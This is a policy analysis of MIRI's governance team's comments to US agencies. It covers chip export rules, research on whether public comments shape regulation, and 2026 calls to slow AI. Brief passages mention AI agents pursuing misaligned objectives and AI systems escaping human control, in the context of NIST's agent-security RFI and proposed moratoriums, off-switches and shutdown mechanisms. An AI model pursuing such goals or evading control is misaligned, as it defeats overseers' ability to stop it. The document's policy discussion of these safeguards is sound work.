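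The chip export rule was meant to keep the most powerful AI in the United States and allied countries while letting ordinary business continue. It would also have helped a government planning to halt AI development, because the largest clusters outside China would have been in a few friendly countries and operators of other big clusters would have been reporting to BIS.

### MIRI's comment of 14 May

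On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". MIRI's comment followed the next day.

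The comment was not obviously wasted effort. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that it addressed US export control policy in general and that other rules would benefit from the same considerations. MIRI may have chosen this broad scope deliberately, since Carnegie had reported on 8 May that the administration intended to repeal the rule. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* similarly offers recommendations for a successor rule. BIS's docket for the Diffusion Rule listed only 67 comments, so MIRI had far less competition for attention than at the White House.

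MIRI generally supported the rule as a way to improve national security and reduce catastrophic risk. It was also more open about its larger goal than it appears to have been in its March submission on the Action Plan, judging by its summary of that submission. One of the comment's four topics was how the rule related to catastrophic risks, "especially the role of a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development". Export controls could support a pause by keeping chips where participating governments can monitor them, but they can't produce one on their own because they don't restrict what American companies train.

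MIRI also raised algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers get the same performance from less computing. A rough calculation shows why this matters for chip limits. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. If a country put its whole allowance of 50,000 chips into one cluster, it would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about two months:

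50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

At the rate the team had cited in 2024, the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, so after two years the same cluster could match the same model in about a week. A single company's yearly allowance of 1,700 chips would take more than four and a half years at first, but about seven months after two years of progress. To hold capabilities steady, BIS would have to cut its limits on computing by about 65% a year. The rule instead raised the permitted size of the largest data centres every year, and Carnegie's experts wanted the licence-free allowance to start lower but then double annually for three years as chips improved. Such increases make sense if the aim is to leave ordinary commerce alone, but if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities out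 of reach, even an unchanged allowance becomes more generous every month.

Another consideration was the rule's focus on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Developers also use chips for later training and for running finished models. This work can be easier to spread over several smaller sites, so a rule designed around a single enormous training run may not cover it.

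MIRI believed that protecting model weights was becoming more important. A rival who steals a trained model's weights gets the benefit of the training without needing the chips for it, so limits on chips are less effective if security is poor. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made a related request for the protection of important models stored abroad.

MIRI proposed specific amendments to the compute allocations and to how BIS defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones. Its summary does not specify whether it wanted the allocations larger or smaller. Carnegie noted that a buyer could exploit the allocations by setting up several shell companies and collecting a licence-free allowance for each.

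The exemption for open models gave some developers an incentive to publish their weights. As CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out, a developer in a middle-group country who trained a model on American-controlled hardware could escape the controls on its weights by publishing them. BIS could close this gap only by restricting publication, which would be legally and politically difficult. Otherwise, it would be restricting closed models while equally capable open ones circulated freely.

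### Chip export policy since the comment

BIS said it was dropping the Diffusion Rule because the rule burdened companies and ranked countries, objections that would apply to almost any worldwide system of limits. It did not cite algorithmic progress, weight security or open models. On the day it announced the rescission, it also issued guidance on chip diversion and warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. So the administration still wanted to deny chips to China, but without rationing them to everyone else.

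BIS loosened the controls on China eight months later. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has officials review some applications to sell chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they should be denied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the change, effective 15 January 2026, covers chips such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have a third party test the chips there, and have safeguards covering its customers and remote access. Some of this information could help with monitoring under an agreement. The policy also puts more powerful chips in China, where the US government would have great difficulty shutting them down.

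Commerce sent a draft of the promised replacement, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official agenda had described it as a way to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined system. But Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. That could have given the US government more information about where chips were going than the Diffusion Rule, which let close allies buy without a licence. An administration official said that discussions of the draft had been preliminary.

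The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the May 2025 announcement about the Diffusion Rule at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The office also decided that the instruction not to enforce it counts as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and lets Congress vote to overturn them. Congress could therefore try to reverse the instruction, though Trump could veto the attempt.

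## Whether commenting changes policy

Comparing a comment with the finished policy doesn't reliably show whether the comment had an effect, because the two may match even if nobody at the agency read the comment, and some effects may never show up in the policy. The table lists four ways a comment could matter and the evidence each would leave.

| Effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Changed text | New wording in the final document that matches the comment and that few others requested, or a statement from the agency that the comment led to the change |
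| A public record | Later citations by courts, officials, legislators or researchers |
| Contact with agency staff | Meeting logs, emails or invitations that followed from the comment |
| A more familiar idea | Officials who begin using the idea and can say where they met it |

The public record matters most for a binding rule, because courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period. But a comment on the record can go out of date. In October 2024 the team told BIS that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. In December 2025 a new analysis on the team's *MIRI TGT Blog* suggested that "catch-up" progress, roughly the fall in compute needed to match what earlier models could do, might be 60-fold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model a year later with less than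 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so an official who relied on the 2024 comment to set a threshold might set it far too high.

### Research on binding rules

Most research on comments looks for changes in the text of rules. Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, compared comments on eleven proposed rules from three agencies with the final rules and found little sign that business had undue influence. But Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments between 1994 and 2001 and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence as its share of the comments grew. That is discouraging for a nonprofit like MIRI, although a few nonbusiness commenters could have been persuasive even if, on average, the group was not.

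More recent work on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, suggests the same. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* used language models to code more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. The final rules tended to reflect the views of well-resourced commenters, but so did the proposals. Letters about a proposal can't have shaped it, so part of the match must come from something else, such as earlier contact or existing agreement with the agency.

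An agency's response also depends on the kind of request. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro examined 708 issues that commenters raised about 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies agreed with 54% of requests to clarify wording, 38% of requests for substantive changes and 14% of legal arguments. It made no difference whether several commenters raised the same issue. Shapiro also suspects that agencies sometimes propose more than they want so they can look responsive by giving some of it up. NIST's handling of the misuse guidance roughly fits Shapiro's figures, since NIST added language about uncertainty but did not adopt the team's red lines.

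*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people comment on rules, measures influence in more detail. It sampled 1,000 cases in which a comment addressed a particular provision, and used a language model to compare the comment with the proposed and final text. The final rule took specific wording from the comment in 13.8% of cases and addressed its concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8%. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and the remaining 35% showed no evidence of influence. A person checked 51 of the cases the model had labeled as borrowed wording and confirmed 80% of them. At that rate, the 13.8% would fall to about 11%, not counting any borrowings the model missed.

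Agencies often cite comments without changing a rule's binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Love studied 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found this was true of about two-thirds of the citations. According to Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, agencies drop or alter most of what they first propose, but they may do so because of new leadership, court decisions or second thoughts rather than comments.

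Sending more comments doesn't seem to help much. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the flood?*, studied 1,049 campaigns of identical or nearly identical comments on 22 Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency cited these campaigns less often than other comments. Its final rules generally didn't make the changes that commenters wanted, especially those sought by the campaigns. The researchers' explanation is that form letters contain little that the agency is legally required to answer.

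In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with expert comments, because the same organization often sends both and uses the letters to show political support. Judge-Lord instead measured whether whole coalitions got what they wanted, and still found little evidence that public pressure directly improved their chances. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, but legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business.

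Direct contact also seems to favour business. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) covers more than 1,500 regulations that the Office of Management and Budget reviewed for the White House. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rule. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

All of this evidence is observational. Groups choose which rules to comment on, and they may put more effort into the ones where they expect to win. The team's comments were detailed and technical, so they are more like the comments agencies use than like form letters, but the research gives no reason to expect a small nonprofit to change a rule often.

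### What happens to answers to an RFI

These percentages don't apply well to requests for information (RFIs). A researcher studying a rule can compare its text before and after the comments, but an RFI usually has no earlier text, and the agency may not publish an explanation of why it took one suggestion and ignored another. The agency may also receive far more answers than it can use, as the White House did.

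An answer to an RFI could have more or less influence than a comment on a proposed rule. A good answer might have more because an RFI comes so early, but that would be very hard to prove. Studies that compare proposed rules with final ones also leave out proposals that an agency abandons, such as Commerce's reporting rule. None of the team's four submissions went through the ordinary sequence of proposed rule, comments and final rule.

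There is less research on open calls for comment. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares three governments' requests for public views on AI. According to its subtitle, policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns. In Australia, nonprofits sent about 14% of the responses, compared with 36% from individuals and about 24% from firms.

On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), promising only that responses "may inform" its work. AI agents are systems that can plan and act with little human oversight. The center asked how to protect them from attack, limit what they can access, and undo their unwanted actions. It told commenters to specify which questions they were answering and to leave out general advice on AI security.

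In its comment request, NIST listed models that "pursue misaligned objectives" without having been tampered with among the security risks. About 18 months earlier, it had left misalignment off its list of generative AI risks, despite the team's request to include it. NIST may have added it because the idea had become more familiar, or because it had seen more evidence since then. The comment request does not mention MIRI.

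*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that more than 80 substantive comments arrived by the March deadline. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks rather than build a new one. Some commenters wanted ways to cut off an agent's credentials at machine speed, isolate it or roll back its actions. These measures would stop a running agent but would not stop the development of a more powerful one.

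NIST then summarized the responses in NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to its abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage people from adopting agents. They also agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. The abstract does not mention shutdown or halting.

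A summary like this is useful for learning what most commenters think, but less so for a commenter with an unusual request, which officials can easily leave out when they describe areas of agreement. It also contains no decision to compare with the comments, because NIST was reporting opinions and had not yet chosen among them.

There is no sign that MIRI responded. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's research page lists no submission, and MIRI is not among the filers in Wallsten and Oh Lam's digest. But the digest is selective and also omits the Future of Life Institute (2026), which responded with answers organized around NIST's technical questions.

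Even so, NIST's guidance may be worth trying to influence. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice, because courts use them to judge whether a company was careful, and government buyers and insurers require them. If NIST recommended a shutdown procedure, a company might adopt it for fear of a lawsuit.

### Open demands and acceptable requests

Groups that commented on the Action Plan approached the same officials in different ways. The Future of Life Institute asked for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control, including those that can improve or copy themselves. It also asked the government to require an off-switch in every advanced AI system, meaning a mechanism that automatically stops the system when it behaves dangerously and needs a person to restart it. This switch would stop one system at a time, so it is much narrower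 than the team's Off Switch.

Another of the institute's proposals came closer to the team's idea. It would require large clusters of advanced chips to receive regular renewal signals from authorized servers. The chips would disable themselves if the signals stopped or if the chips left an approved area, so whoever controlled the signals could shut down a cluster by withholding them.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, went further in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). It wanted a new regulator to license AI developers and data centres, prohibit superintelligence, and order the shutdown of dangerous models. Licensing would start at 10²⁵ operations for training, a tenth of the threshold in Commerce's reporting rule, and at 10¹⁷ operations per second for data centres, or about 100 H100 chips. ControlAI also called for an international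 deal that included China.

METR left the decision about whether to halt AI development for later. It asked the government for better security and measurement standards, and also to prepare interventions "as future circumstances may warrant", such as compulsory reporting of large training runs and outside oversight of developers' safety plans. An official could agree to prepare these interventions without deciding whether AI was about to become dangerous.

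By contrast, Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) called for "permissionless" development, support for open models and a refusal to sign AI treaties. It argued that societies that turn away from technology end up at the mercy of those that don't, citing Japan, which largely closed itself to the West in 1603 and could not resist American warships in 1853. It also dismissed much AI safety research as "rigged experiments". The final plan suited this group better than ControlAI, but the White House had asked for ways to extend American dominance before either group wrote its comment.

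Some evidence supports making requests that different people can accept. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies are especially likely to change rules for coalitions of different kinds of organizations. A request for better government testing could attract security hawks, AI companies and people worried about extinction, but most of that coalition would not support a request for a moratorium.

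If a comment proposes measures without openly demanding a halt, officials can accept the measures, reject the reason for them, and use them to race ahead on AI. An open demand makes the purpose of the measures clear and puts on record that a serious organization wanted a halt, but it may also make officials less willing to consider the commenter's other proposals. We can't tell from the docket which effect is larger, because the administration was unlikely to accept a moratorium however anyone worded it.

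A comment can be candid and still show some tact. The Future of Life Institute put its proposed moratorium under the heading of protecting the presidency from losing power to AI, and suggested close consultation with the White House Faith Office. Jason Van Beek, who wrote the comment, had spent 20 years advising John Thune, now the Senate majority leader. Such connections might help a group reach officials, but Dwidar and Thomas (2024) found no link between hiring former officials and success in regulatory lobbying. They used plagiarism-detection software to measure success by how much of a comment's wording appeared in the final rule, so they would have missed influence through a phone call.

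### What a comment costs

US tax law makes agency comments attractive to charities. A charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code may do only limited lobbying, but the limit applies to attempts to influence legislation. A comment to an agency about a regulation, guidance or a plan generally doesn't count toward it.

For lobbying proper, a charity can choose a test based on spending. It may then spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million. For a charity spending $8 million a year, as MIRI projected for 2026, the sum is

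$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $325,000 = $550,000

Charities that don't choose the spending test face a vaguer rule that lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of their activities. Under the spending test, a treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representative starts negotiating it, so a charity can publish a model treaty before then without using any of its lobbying allowance.

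The larger drawback of commenting is the time it takes. MIRI does not say how long its comments took, but if each took one researcher four weeks, the eight policy comments on its research page, one of which went to senators rather than an agency, would have taken 32 weeks of work over about 14 months. That is a noticeable but manageable amount for a team of about four.

Some of the work also served other purposes. A week after telling NIST that tests of AI models were unreliable, the team published *Declare and Justify*, a short paper arguing that regulators should make developers defend the assumptions behind such tests. In December 2024 it published a longer report on what the tests can and cannot show. Turning this research into a comment probably took little extra work, and the deadline may have helped.

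### The team's work since May 2025

As of November 2026, the team's research page lists no agency comment after its 14 May 2025 comment on the Diffusion Rule. The list may be incomplete, since MIRI has described such comments as a regular part of the team's work, but there is no public trace of a later submission. The page does not explain the gap.

The closest thing to a policy comment since then is a blog post of 7 November 2025. The team labelled it a policy comment, but it was about legislation and no agency had requested it. In the post, the team called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act "an exciting step" toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit to a federal testing programme before deployment.

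Eleven days later the team released its draft international agreement, which it describes as a way to halt progress toward superintelligence. Over the following week, it published posts answering likely objections. One covered member countries that might run secret projects, another covered countries that refused to join, and a third compared the members to a defensive military alliance. None of the team's four comments to agencies had described a halt in nearly this much detail.

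In 2026 the team focused on whether anyone could enforce such an agreement. It studied how inspectors might detect hidden training from signals chips give off, whether developers could evade limits by spreading training over many sites, and how to verify a ban on certain research. *The Closing Window* came out in June. In August the team proposed a way to predict which "warning shots" (alarming events that might persuade society to act) would lead to an effective response.

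### Calls to slow down in 2026

Slowing AI became a national issue in 2026 through channels other than government comment requests. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

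In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their labs. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposals fall well short of a Halt. But they include outside evaluations and auditors inside companies, which were both on the team's list of measures for a Halt.

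No public evidence links the letter or Amodei's proposals to the team's comments. Similar ideas had circulated among AI researchers for years, and company employees had their own view of what the newest models could do. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies shaping rules for their own benefit. Alliance for the Future had made the same charge against AI companies in the Action Plan docket 20 months earlier.
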